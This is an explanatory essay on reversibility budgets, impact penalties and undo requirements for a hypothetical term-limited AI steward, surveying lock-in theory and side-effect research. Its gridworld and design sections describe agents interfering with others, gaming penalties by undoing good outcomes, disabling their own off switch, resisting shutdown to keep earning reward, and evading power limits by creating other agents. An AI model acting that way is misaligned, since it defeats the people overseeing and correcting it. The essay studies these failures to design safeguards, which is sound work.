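# Reversibility budgets and undo requirements for a temporary AI steward

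## Temporary AI stewards and the acts that outlast their term

An AI steward is an AI system that is far more capable than people and holds delegated authority over some of civilization's affairs. The grant of authority, called its mandate, sets out what the steward may decide, the conditions it must meet and a fixed term after which its power ends. No such steward exists today. The idea attracts interest because a very capable AI might handle some problems that governments handle badly, such as holding rival states to a treaty or watching for threats to human survival. Few people would want to hand over that kind of power permanently, so a term limit looks like the natural compromise.

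An expiry date protects less than it seems to, because it limits how long the steward holds power but not how long its acts last. A steward could govern for ten years, step down on schedule, and leave behind altered species, published weapons designs or a police force that no living official knows how to run. Its successors would have full authority over these matters, but the steward would already have settled them.

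### The mandate

A fairly precise description of such a role comes from Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a work of political theory about what happens when the governed cannot follow the thinking of whoever governs them. Rost calls the role "bounded superintelligent authority" and sets five conditions for it:

- An AI system that substantially exceeds every person and human institution, across a broad range of governing tasks, holds a defined role in a structure with several levels of government.
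- A constitution confines its authority to a stated domain, such as resolving failures of coordination, monitoring existential risk or verifying compliance with a treaty.
- National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything that nobody has explicitly delegated upward.
- Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
- The arrangement needs periodic reauthorization.

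These conditions rule out a world government and the replacement of democracy. But Rost doesn't say how often the system must be reauthorized, or what should happen to its works if people decline to renew it.

Rost then tests the role against six requirements taken from political theory and AI safety research, and finds structural failures on four. Citizens could not assess the reasons behind the system's decisions. The system could interfere in their lives at will, even if it never did. Its remit would tend to grow. Giving one system that much responsibility also creates a single point of failure. Rost assumes throughout that the system tries to carry out its mandate, so none of these failures depends on it being treacherous. One objection is that a governor that outthinks every voter was bound to fail tests built from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results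 for existing institutions (central banks largely pass on accountability, for example), so they are not simply designed to produce failures. That seems fair, but those results do not show that a superintelligent system could have passed.

Rost found no established literature that directly addresses a role like this, and offers no implementation. A short search also found no complete design with a term, a limit on permanent acts and a procedure for handing power back, though parts of one exist.

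The closest proposal to a temporary AI steward is probably the "AI Nanny" that AI researcher Ben Goertzel described in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. This would be a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers that holds off the arrival of far stronger AI, either forever or until people better understand how to manage it. A summary on the Alignment Forum lists some preliminary components: a global surveillance network, control of humanity's robots, inhibitions against modifying its own goals, and an eventual transfer of control. A critic pointed out in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny* that one of the rules, an inhibition against acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose, does little if the AI can choose how to present an act or can split an objectionable one into innocent-looking pieces.

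*Time to think about ASI constitutions* calls for a founding document for superintelligence. It recommends a short text that does not favor humans over other species, and it lists locking in flawed values as one risk. But it recommends neither a term of office nor a limit on permanent acts. The remaining parts come from other fields. Economists have worked out the value of postponing a permanent decision, constitutions from the Roman dictatorship onward have set time limits on emergency power, and software engineers have built ways to roll back what AI agents do.

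### Why an expiry date is not enough

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a short hold on power can become a very long one. In his example, the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. During those years they secure a probable further 20, and in those 20 they develop the means to hold on for another 40. They couldn't have secured all 70 years at the start, but they only needed enough security in each period to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

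MacAskill repeats the sequence in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* and infers that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent, which matters for term limits. Entrenchment can also extend to more things as well as last longer. A group might begin by securing only its own position and later start fixing particular laws, without having a grand plan at any stage.

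All this is a thought experiment. MacAskill's closest historical example is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of its founders' liberal values for over 250 years. Even in that case, his account of the long run depends on the United States winning a race to superintelligence and then building those values into institutions that AI enforces. Many past rulers also failed to extend ten years in power to thirty. MacAskill replies that past regimes fell for reasons that advanced AI could remove: rulers died, their successors held different values, rebels organized, and new technology upset the balance of power.

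In the 10-20-40 story, the same leaders stay in office throughout. A steward that obeys its term breaks the sequence at year ten, which is a real protection. But others can continue the sequence using what the steward built. If it spent its term equipping one ruling group with an automated army, that group could begin its own 20 years in power as soon as the steward leaves.

The outcome to fear is lock-in, in which some feature of the world becomes stable for a very long time. MacAskill's Forethought essay favors a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature is locked in once notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. This can happen even if the world keeps changing and nobody remains in charge. If a ten-year steward's choices decide which of two countries dominates the following centuries, the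 lock-in happened during the term, even though governments keep changing afterward.

People may also fail to end the steward's mandate when its term is up. Rost describes three ways the role would expand. A legislature that sees the system outperform human agencies in one field may sensibly give it another, with a democratic vote at every step. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, the system may act beyond its mandate and win approval afterward because the action worked. Policy fields also overlap, so a system that can see the connections between them always has grounds to expand into the next one. By the expiry date, ending the mandate could mean giving up services that no human institution still knows how to provide.

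Three limits apply to the acts themselves. A reversibility budget caps the total residual loss a steward may cause during a period. Residual loss is the loss that remains after every available repair, recovery and compensation. Before each act, the steward must also prepare a rollback plan, which is a procedure for restoring whatever the act changes. Finally, a duty to preserve options requires the steward to keep the pre-mandate option set restorable at the end of the term. This set consists of the futures people could have brought about when the mandate began.

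Somebody applying any of these has to decide which acts people can undo.

### What makes an act irreversible

Taken literally, "irreversible" could describe every change or none. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those working hours forever. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, make the opposite point that, given enough time, energy and resources, people could in principle undo the effects of any change.

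An act is irreversible if specified people cannot undo its effects within a specified time, at a specified cost and with specified means. Changing any of these four conditions can change whether an act counts as irreversible.

In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) define irreversibility relative to a party X, which may be a single person or all of humanity. A change is irreversible for X if three conditions hold: (1) its effects will probably last for X's lifetime or longer, (2) X neither has nor can acquire the capacities and resources to undo them, and (3) the change destroys something that X has reason to regard as having no substitute, or creates something that X has reason to regard as having no equivalent. A new law can therefore be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government. The 99-year land leases that Tanzania has granted to foreign investors need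 not be irreversible for the country, but they will outlast the smallholder farmer who loses the land. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if all of humanity could not reverse it, as when a language dies with its last speaker, and locally irreversible if only some smaller group could not.

Definitions of irreversibility can disagree even when they specify a timescale for recovery. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the panel's fifth assessment report, a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change took. The sixth report instead compares recovery time with whatever timescale is of interest. A change that builds up over 200 years and fades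 over 220 is therefore reversible under the fifth report's definition but irreversible under the sixth's for anyone concerned with the next 50 years.

Reversibility becomes a matter of degree when it is measured by cost. Sunstein suggests asking how much it would cost people to reverse an effect, since even lost forests can be restored at sufficient expense. Ruhl (2007), in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, calls the far end of this scale "high-resistance irreversibility", where returning a system to its earlier course may take more effort than a society can manage, assuming anyone can work out how.

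Both IPCC definitions count only recovery through natural processes, not engineering. The equivalent choice for a steward is whether to count recovery that depends on the steward's help. If the steward could undo an act in a week but people alone could not undo it in a century, the act becomes irreversible when the steward's mandate ends.

The answers can also change after the act. Pols and Romijn point out in their 2017 paper that a community that suffers a lasting loss becomes less able to recover from the next one. It may then be unable to undo a change it could once have undone, even though the change is no bigger.

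People use "irreversible" in different senses. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks where each applies and whether it only describes or also judges. In thermodynamics, irreversibility is associated with entropy (roughly, the tendency of energy to spread out). Buhr and colleagues treat this sense as neutral and note that complete reversibility is unattainable in the real world. Everything a steward does is irreversible in this sense, so it doesn't help distinguish one act from another. In medicine, the word usually describes damage that no treatment can repair, so it already implies that something has gone wrong. Economists, as Sunstein explains, call an investment irreversible when the investor cannot recover the money. Spending on advertising is irreversible and buying bonds is not, while office equipment falls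 in between because it resells for much less than it cost. The economic sense suits a steward's investment in a power station, but it is a poor way to describe the loss of a language.

Sunstein distinguishes two reasons why irreversibility matters. The first is that it removes flexibility. People who expect to know more later have reason to give something up now to keep a choice open, and economists call the worth of that open choice its option value. The second is that the thing lost, such as a species of elephant, was distinctive and has no real substitute. Sunstein stresses that distinctive goods are not infinitely valuable and that people trade them against others all the time. Somebody could try to calculate a premium for lost flexibility, but for the loss of a distinctive good there is no such number, only a warning against classing it under "costs". This is awkward for a reversibility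 budget, because a cap on a total needs amounts that add up. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, extends the same two conceptions beyond ecology to public health and medical practice.

Natural scientists often leave "irreversible" undefined. Buhr and colleagues screened the full text of 996 articles on human-caused environmental change, found 91 that used the concept substantively, and reported that 74.7 percent of the 91 gave no explicit definition. Some scientists use the word relatively, for a change that people will not see reversed on a human timescale although it might reverse over a longer one. Others use it categorically, for a terminal event such as extinction. A relative claim holds for some ways of filling in the four blanks, while a categorical claim holds for all of them. The review left out work on combined social and ecological systems, so it offers little evidence about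 how people apply the word to institutions. The drafters of a mandate that simply banned "irreversible acts" would have much less to guide them than scientists who can measure forests and ice sheets.

They would also ban too much. Ruhl, after discussions with Manson, insists that irreversibility is not bad in itself, and Pols and Romijn give education as an example of an irreversible change for the better. People might well want a steward to end a disease permanently. Caution therefore needs a justification beyond permanence, and Kai Spiekermann's chapter *Irreversible Loss* (2022) offers three possible ones: it is prudent to keep options open under uncertainty, people care about some goods beyond their own lifetimes, and they may have duties to later generations.

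### Four acts of a ten-year steward

Imagine a steward with a ten-year mandate that does the following.

- It releases a gene drive against malaria mosquitoes. A gene drive is a genetic change engineered to pass to nearly all offspring, so that it spreads through a wild population by itself.
- It publishes a powerful dual-use technology, one that would help doctors and weapon-makers alike. Nobody can make the readers forget it.
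- It automates the courts and the police.
- It launches self-copying space probes toward other stars.

MacAskill's Forethought essay gives reasons to take the probes seriously, though they sound the most remote of the four. Minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would likely be enough to send small craft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies outside it. They could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A recall order is therefore conceivable, but it would be very slow to arrive. A signal that leaves Earth one year after a probe traveling at 99 percent of light speed needs 99 years to catch up. If settled star systems prove easy to defend, whoever gets there first may be able to keep them indefinitely.

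The courts and police are the best place to test the four blanks because nothing about them looks permanent. Suppose the steward has replaced a country's judges and officers with AI systems that enforce a written constitution, and the steward's mandate has just ended. The national legislature has four years to undo the change, with a budget of twice what the country used to spend on justice over such a period. It can use human recruits and has the full cooperation of the AI systems. Under these conditions, the act is probably reversible. The legislature changes the law, and the AI systems hand over the case files and keep order while people train to replace them.

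If a legislature has four years and a generous budget to change a steward's constitution, but the machines do not cooperate, its chances depend on how the steward built the system. MacAskill describes how a thorough builder would make such a constitution last. The builder would train an AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution and give it power over military and law-enforcement machines, which would also watch for attempts to build disloyal ones. The builder would store copies of the AI in several places in case somebody destroyed one, and would periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. The legislature would have no obvious way to begin making a change that this constitution forbade. If the system were simpler and had an off switch in a government building, the legislature would probably succeed after an expensive few years.

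Even with the plainer system, the change gets harder to undo the longer the legislature waits. A judge who was 55 when the machines took over near the start of the term is about 65 at the handover, and law schools have had little reason to train trial lawyers in between. If the legislature waits another ten years, there may be hardly anyone left who has ever run a hearing, and the same budget no longer covers the job, even though the steward has done nothing further.

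A person whom the automated courts have wrongly convicted cannot repeal anything, however long they wait. The legislature can quash the conviction and pay damages. This is compensation, which makes up for an effect that nobody can exactly undo. If the person has already served six years, those years remain a residual loss even after a complete return to human courts.

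## Measuring how many options an act closes

A cap on total loss needs a number for each act. The most developed attempt to produce such numbers comes from research on AI agents in toy worlds, where a programmer can list every possible situation and check which ones an agent can still reach. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed a measure that much of the later work builds on, and they revised it in 2019. They were studying side effects, meaning unnecessary damage an agent does while pursuing its goal. For example, a robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase in its path.

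Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state (a complete description of the world) at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $r$ is the task reward. The function $d$ measures how far the resulting state is from a comparison state $s'$, called the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

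A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A ban on irreversible acts would rule out making an omelette, however much people wanted one, because it requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, a large enough reward can justify breaking the eggs, while saving a few seconds doesn't justify breaking the vase. Choosing $d$ and $s'$ is the hard part.

### From one state to all of them

Reachability is how surely, and if wished how quickly, one state can be brought about from another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

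$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is above 0 and at most 1, and $\max$ gives the highest value any policy achieves.

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, a state 100 steps away has about 0.37, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, $R$ is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching $y$, however long it takes. The choice of $\gamma_r$ would matter a lot for a steward, because without discounting, cutting down a forest that will certainly regrow in 300 years counts as no loss.

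The simplest penalty is unreachability, which looks only at whether the agent can get back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$$

Relative reachability looks at every state instead. It is the average fall in reachability over all $n$ possible states, numbered $x_1$ to $x_n$:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t;x_i) - R(s_t;x_i)\big)$$

Take a world with eight states, all reachable before the agent acts. Nothing changes by itself, so the baseline is the starting state. There is no discounting, so each $R$ is 1 or 0. Act A leaves six states reachable and act B leaves two. Both make the starting state unreachable.

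- Unreachability gives both acts $1 - 0 = 1$, the highest possible score.
- Relative reachability gives act A $2/8 = 0.25$, because two of the eight states went from 1 to 0.
- It gives act B $6/8 = 0.75$.

With discounting, delays also count. If an act closes nothing but moves a state from 10 steps away to 20, the reachability of that state falls from about 0.90 to 0.82, and the drop counts toward the act's score.

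The $\max(0, \ldots)$ in the formula means that newly opened options don't cancel closed ones. This distinguishes relative reachability from empowerment, an older measure of roughly how much control an agent has over what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing a fall in empowerment would miss some cases where an agent destroys one thing and replaces it with another, because the agent's control can stay the same. A steward that wiped out a language and introduced a new one could avoid the penalty in the same way.

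Attainable utility, which the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues developed from the first version of relative reachability, replaces states with goals. The designer picks $m$ reward functions, each of which expresses something an agent might want. $V_j(s)$ is the most discounted reward an agent could collect under reward function number $j$ starting from state $s$. The penalty is the average change in that value:

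$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big|V_j(s_t) - V_j(s'_t)\big|$$

If the designer includes one reward function per state, each giving a reward of 1 for reaching that state, acts A and B again score 0.25 and 0.75. The designer could instead include only two goals, both still achievable after act A but only one after act B. Act A would then score 0 and act B would score 0.5, although neither act has changed.

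Taking the absolute value counts gains as much as losses, which discourages an agent from accumulating power but also penalizes improvements. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, note that an agent may get around such a limit on its power by creating other agents. Krakovna and colleagues tested both summaries with both measures, since either measure can be used with either summary.

Neither formula determines which options matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some states far more than others. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna doubted that any impact measure could be both useful and neutral about values. In one example from the discussion, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, and whether that matters depends on whether the water was special to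 somebody. The scores also depend on how the designer divides the world into states.

### Which world to compare with

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, and each has a fairly natural translation for a steward.

- **Starting state.** The comparison is with the world as the agent found it. For a steward, this is the world before the mandate.
- **Inaction throughout.** The comparison is with the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. For a steward, this is the world had there been no steward.
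- **Inaction at the last step**, which the researchers call stepwise inaction. The comparison is with the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its most recent action. For a steward, this is the world had it skipped its latest act.

Suppose a steward closes a port in year six. Since the mandate began, it has also built a railway, and a war it had no part in has destroyed a city. All three count as changes if the baseline is the world before the mandate. Only the railway and the port closure count if the baseline is the world with no steward, and only the port closure counts if the baseline is the world in which the steward skipped its latest act.

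Having a steward that does nothing is not quite the same as having no steward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings. An idle steward might deter an invasion, or lead a government to stop training its own officials.

The last-step baseline also needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it shatters, the agent's latest action is something else. Researchers correct for this by simulating forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent idle in each. The vase breaks only in the simulation that starts from the actual state, so the agent is penalized for the breakage at the step when it drops the vase.

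### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of measure and baseline in gridworlds, tiny board games where the agent moves one square at a time. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored its behavior on a scale the agent couldn't see, where 1 was the best possible and 0 was the bad behavior the game tested for.

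The Sushi game tests for interference, which means stopping changes the agent did not cause. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere, and knocking the dish off the belt does not change how quickly it can get there. With the starting state as baseline, the agent removed the dish under both relative reachability and attainable utility, for a score of 0. Eating the sushi closes every option that involves it, and with that baseline the agent is penalized for lost options even when other people cause the loss. With either inaction baseline, the agent let the person eat.

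A steward scored against a "world before the mandate" baseline would have the same reason to meddle. If two countries decided to merge, or a town voted to demolish its old bridge, some earlier states would become unreachable, and the steward could improve its score by preventing the merger or demolition.

The Vase game tests for offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own earlier effects. This time the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. When a discounted measure was used with inaction throughout as the baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back to be smashed. The vase breaks in the baseline, so once the agent has saved it, states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than in the baseline, and the agent incurs a small penalty at every step until the vase breaks. When the measure had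 no discounting and counted only losses, the agent left the rescued vase off the belt, because it could still break the vase at any time and so had closed no option.

In the equivalent case for a steward, it receives credit on the day it ends an epidemic, and its baseline is the world with no steward, in which a hundred thousand people die. Their survival could count as a deviation from that baseline for the rest of the term, so a steward that cared only about its score might gain by letting the disease return.

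In the Box game, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it can't be moved again, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it remains movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Unreachability therefore gave both moves the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route. Relative reachability and attainable utility led it to push the box to the right, because a box in the corner rules out many more states.

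These are the results for the discounted versions of two of the measures:

| Game and measure | Starting state | Inaction throughout | Inaction at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | safe | safe | safe |
| Sushi, relative reachability | removes the dish | safe | safe |
| Vase, unreachability | safe | puts the vase back | safe |
| Vase, relative reachability | safe | puts the vase back | safe |
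| Box, unreachability | corner | corner | corner |
| Box, relative reachability | safe | safe | safe |

Unreachability avoids failure in the Sushi game only by accident. Krakovna explained to AXRP that the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and doesn't influence the agent's choices. A steward would be in this position almost at once, because the exact world of the day before its mandate is gone by the next morning. From then on, an unreachability penalty with that baseline would not discourage any further act.

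In a fourth game, the agent could disable its own off switch. When the baseline was the agent doing nothing throughout the game, relative reachability and attainable utility failed to prevent this if they counted only losses, but succeeded if they penalized any change. This is a problem for a rule about preserving options, because a steward that makes itself impossible to remove may not have closed any of *its own* options.

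The researchers also tried eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty and each game, and kept the one with the best hidden score. A legislature can't run a ten-year mandate eight times and keep the best one. The usual alternative is to start with a very cautious setting and relax it gradually, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can then go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

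### When undoing is the right thing to do

On these results, inaction at the last step looked like the best baseline, but Krakovna changed her mind within about a year. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The last-step baseline, with its forward simulation, penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. A baseline of inaction throughout compares the outcome with a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent can reduce its penalty by closing the door.

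*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted as Vika (2020), uses a car as its example instead of a door. The agent accelerates toward its destination and then meets a red light with a pedestrian crossing. Driving on is now the default, so the last-step baseline gives the agent no reason to brake.

This flaw is serious for temporary power. Suppose a steward suspends elections during an emergency. A year later, the suspension is the default, and holding an election would count as an impact. The one baseline that avoided both interference and offsetting in the gridworlds would reward this steward for leaving the suspension in place when its term ends.

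So some offsetting is good. The post proposes that an agent should undo effects that were only a means to its goal, such as the open door, and keep effects that were part of the goal, such as the rescued vase. To achieve this, Krakovna suggests using a baseline in which the agent never acts, and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose points by smashing the vase.

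Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage in the states it is protecting. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a new reason to avoid being switched off, which is a problem for a temporary steward. They suggest mapping cause and effect instead, so that an agent may undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal, but they have no version of this for tasks without a distinct goal. They call offsetting an unsolved problem. Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that she had no good answer to the choice of baseline either, and that she found it hard to separate the benefits of a finished task from its side effects.

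Offsetting an effect becomes riskier over time. Naiff and Goel argue that undoing a recent, temporary effect can be useful, but that reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm because people have made decisions based on it. If a steward built a railway in its first year, towns may depend on it by the tenth. Tearing it up would bring the world closer to what it would have been without the steward, but would also ruin the people who live in those towns.

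Both inaction baselines also require a definition of "doing nothing". Krakovna said in the interview that a toy world usually has a do-nothing action, but that the idea isn't well defined in the real world. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. If a steward were running a power grid, skipping its latest act could cause a blackout, and almost anything it did would look good compared with that.

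### The future-tasks version

The 2020 paper also gives a reason to care about closed options. Side effects matter because somebody may later want to do something else in the same world. The agent therefore earns extra reward for remaining able to complete tasks nobody has set yet. In the experiments, a future task meant reaching one particular state, and every state was equally likely to be the target.

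On its own, this reward brings back interference, since an agent that might later need the sushi has a reason to take it from the person eating it. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents set out for the goal of future task $i$, and the reward arrives only when both are there:

$$V_i^*(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

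Here $s$ is the real agent's state, $s'$ is the reference agent's state, $N_i$ is the number of steps from each state to the goal by the best route, and $\gamma$ is again a discount factor. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the reference agent is 10 steps from the goal. If the real agent's side effects have left it 20 steps away, the value drops from about 0.90 to 0.82. If the real agent is only 5 steps away, the value stays at 0.90, so it gains nothing from doing better than the default. If the reference agent can never reach the goal because somebody has eaten the sushi, the value is 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to grab the dish.

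In a world without chance, this gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The researchers proved that it also removes interference in such a world, meaning that an agent with no task can't do better than follow the baseline. Chance complicates this, as in Krakovna's interview example of a person who has a 10 percent probability of walking in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the dish alone if the person is coming, and it also shouldn't destroy the dish if the person isn't. An average over the two cases captures neither requirement, and a steward would face many such cases.

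In some experiments, the agent collected coins on a board where it could get boxes stuck. With two boxes, an ordinary agent got both stuck. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the start did no better, because picking up a coin already made returning impossible, and after that the reward gave it no reason to keep the boxes free. The exact future-tasks method left both boxes free, but it ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the values instead could handle the larger board, but it got about one box stuck per round.

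### What researchers have done with the measures since 2025

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a version of attainable utility as one part of a design for corrigible AI, meaning AI that stays open to correction and shutdown. The assistant in this design has five goals in strict order: defer to the human, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, have little impact, and only then do its task. The low-impact goal is

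$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\Big|$$

The assistant can't see the true state of the world, so it assigns a probability to every possible state. These probabilities are its belief, written $b$ before the act and $b'$ afterward. The $u_i$ are $k$ auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1, such as whether the off switch works or whether the power supply is intact. Suppose the designer lists only those two. If an act lowers the assistant's confidence that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6 and doesn't change its confidence that the power supply is intact, $U_4$ is $-(0.3 + 0)/2 = -0.15$.

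Unlike the older measure, the formula compares how good the states are rather than the best an agent could achieve from them, so it tracks options only if the designer writes them into the utilities. In the one-round setting for which Nayebi defines it, doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it is, and nobody else's actions interfere. The ranking also brings back the omelette problem, because Nayebi sets the weights so that the task can't outweigh the low-impact goal. That goal therefore works more like a ban than a penalty that success at the task could offset.

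Nayebi proves that in the one-round game the best policy for such an assistant is to wait for human approval, tell the truth and keep the impact penalty at zero. Another theorem, for many rounds and imperfectly learned goals, gives an upper bound on the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step.

The many-round theorem applies only to agents that discount the future very steeply. Each safety margin must exceed $2W\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $W$ is the sum of the weights on the five goals, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's largest possible payoff. The margin for low impact can't be larger than that goal's own weight, which is less than a quarter of $W$ because three of the other weights are larger. So $\gamma$ must be below 1/9, and an agent with such a discount factor values an outcome ten steps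 away at less than a three-billionth of the same outcome now. The theorem is therefore probably of little use for a steward that plans over ten years.

Nayebi reports that a low-impact signal computed from a language model's internal representations works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data, and work on extending the signal to open-ended actions such as writing code is still in progress.

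Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applied the general form of the attainable-utility penalty to current language-model agents working on software repairs and text-based games. They replaced the attainable values with scores from weaker AI overseers, so the penalty measures how differently the overseers rate an act and a cautious alternative, and no longer measures options as such. They caution that their method controls a long-run rate of violations and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which are what people would fear most from a steward.

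All of these measures count what the *agent* can still do, which is a bigger problem for a steward than for a robot in a room. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point this out for reachability and attainable utility. *Be Considerate* (2021) and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describe the future-tasks reward in the same way. On any of these measures, a steward that automated the courts would incur almost no penalty as long as it could bring back human judges itself, even if no legislature could. In reply to Krakovna's post, Turner gave a smaller example, in which an attainable-utility penalty may never register a broken vase on the other side of the planet because the agent was never going to use it.

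Heitzig and Potham measure people's options instead. For each person $h$ and each goal $g$ that the person might have, they compute $C_h^g$, a discounted probability that the person attains the goal, given how people actually behave rather than how a perfect planner would. The person's power is then

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} \left(C_h^{g}\right)^{\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is a number above 1 (they suggest 2) that favors reliable options over long shots. Somebody who can choose among $k$ certain outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. In the world with eight states, ignoring discounting, a person who could bring about any of them starts with 3 bits. Act A leaves about 2.6 bits and act B leaves 1. The total for a population gives more weight to people who have little power, so a steward couldn't make up for disempowering villagers by giving a president more choices.

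This measure is closer to the pre-mandate option set, since it counts what *people* can bring about. Its drawback is that the AI tries to increase human power, though not to the absolute maximum, instead of matching a baseline. It may therefore have a reason to stop people from closing their own options, much like the agent that took away the sushi. The work is also still theoretical. It assumes a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, and an AI that already has a model of how that world and its people behave. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also relied on a world model, and Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation to a companion paper.

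Other recent work scales up by estimating simpler quantities. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) infers an agent's influence over its surroundings from text records of the agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026), a system for AI agents that operate software tools, uses a catalog of how types of things relate to give each action a graded reversibility score, without working out which states remain reachable.

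Exact calculation is possible in very small worlds. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents in 60 such worlds, where just reading a record can remove a later option, and a solver finds the best course of action. The exact version of relative reachability requires calculating the reachability of every state from every other state. A world described by only 40 yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states, and so about a trillion trillion pairs to check. Krakovna and colleagues considered the exact calculation intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld and suggested using a sample of representative states instead.

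## Capping irreversible acts with a budget

Nobody could calculate exactly how many options a steward's act would close, but a cap on total loss can work with rough estimates. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) designed such a cap for fleets of software agents that move money, deploy code and delete data, and tested it on a simulated purchasing department. A cap is one of four ways to limit irreversible acts, and each allows something the others forbid.

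### Four kinds of limit

Suppose people score the benefit and the residual loss of every act in points. The four limits might then read as follows.

- **Ban.** The steward may not do anything with a residual loss above 1 point.
- **Count.** The steward may do at most ten things that cause any residual loss.
- **Penalty.** The steward may do anything whose benefit exceeds its residual loss.
- **Cap.** The steward may do anything until its residual losses add up to 100 points.

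Only one of the four limits allows each of these plans in full:

| Plan | Total loss | Allowed only by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 acts, each with a loss of 0.5 and a benefit of 0.2 | 500 | Ban |
| One act with a loss of 500 and a benefit of 100 | 500 | Count |
| 20 acts, each with a loss of 50 and a benefit of 80 | 1,000 | Penalty |
| 40 acts, each with a loss of 2 and a benefit of 1 | 80 | Cap |

Only the cap limits the total to 100 whatever the steward does. But as the last row shows, it lets the steward use up its allowance on acts that do more harm than good, so it also needs some test of benefit.

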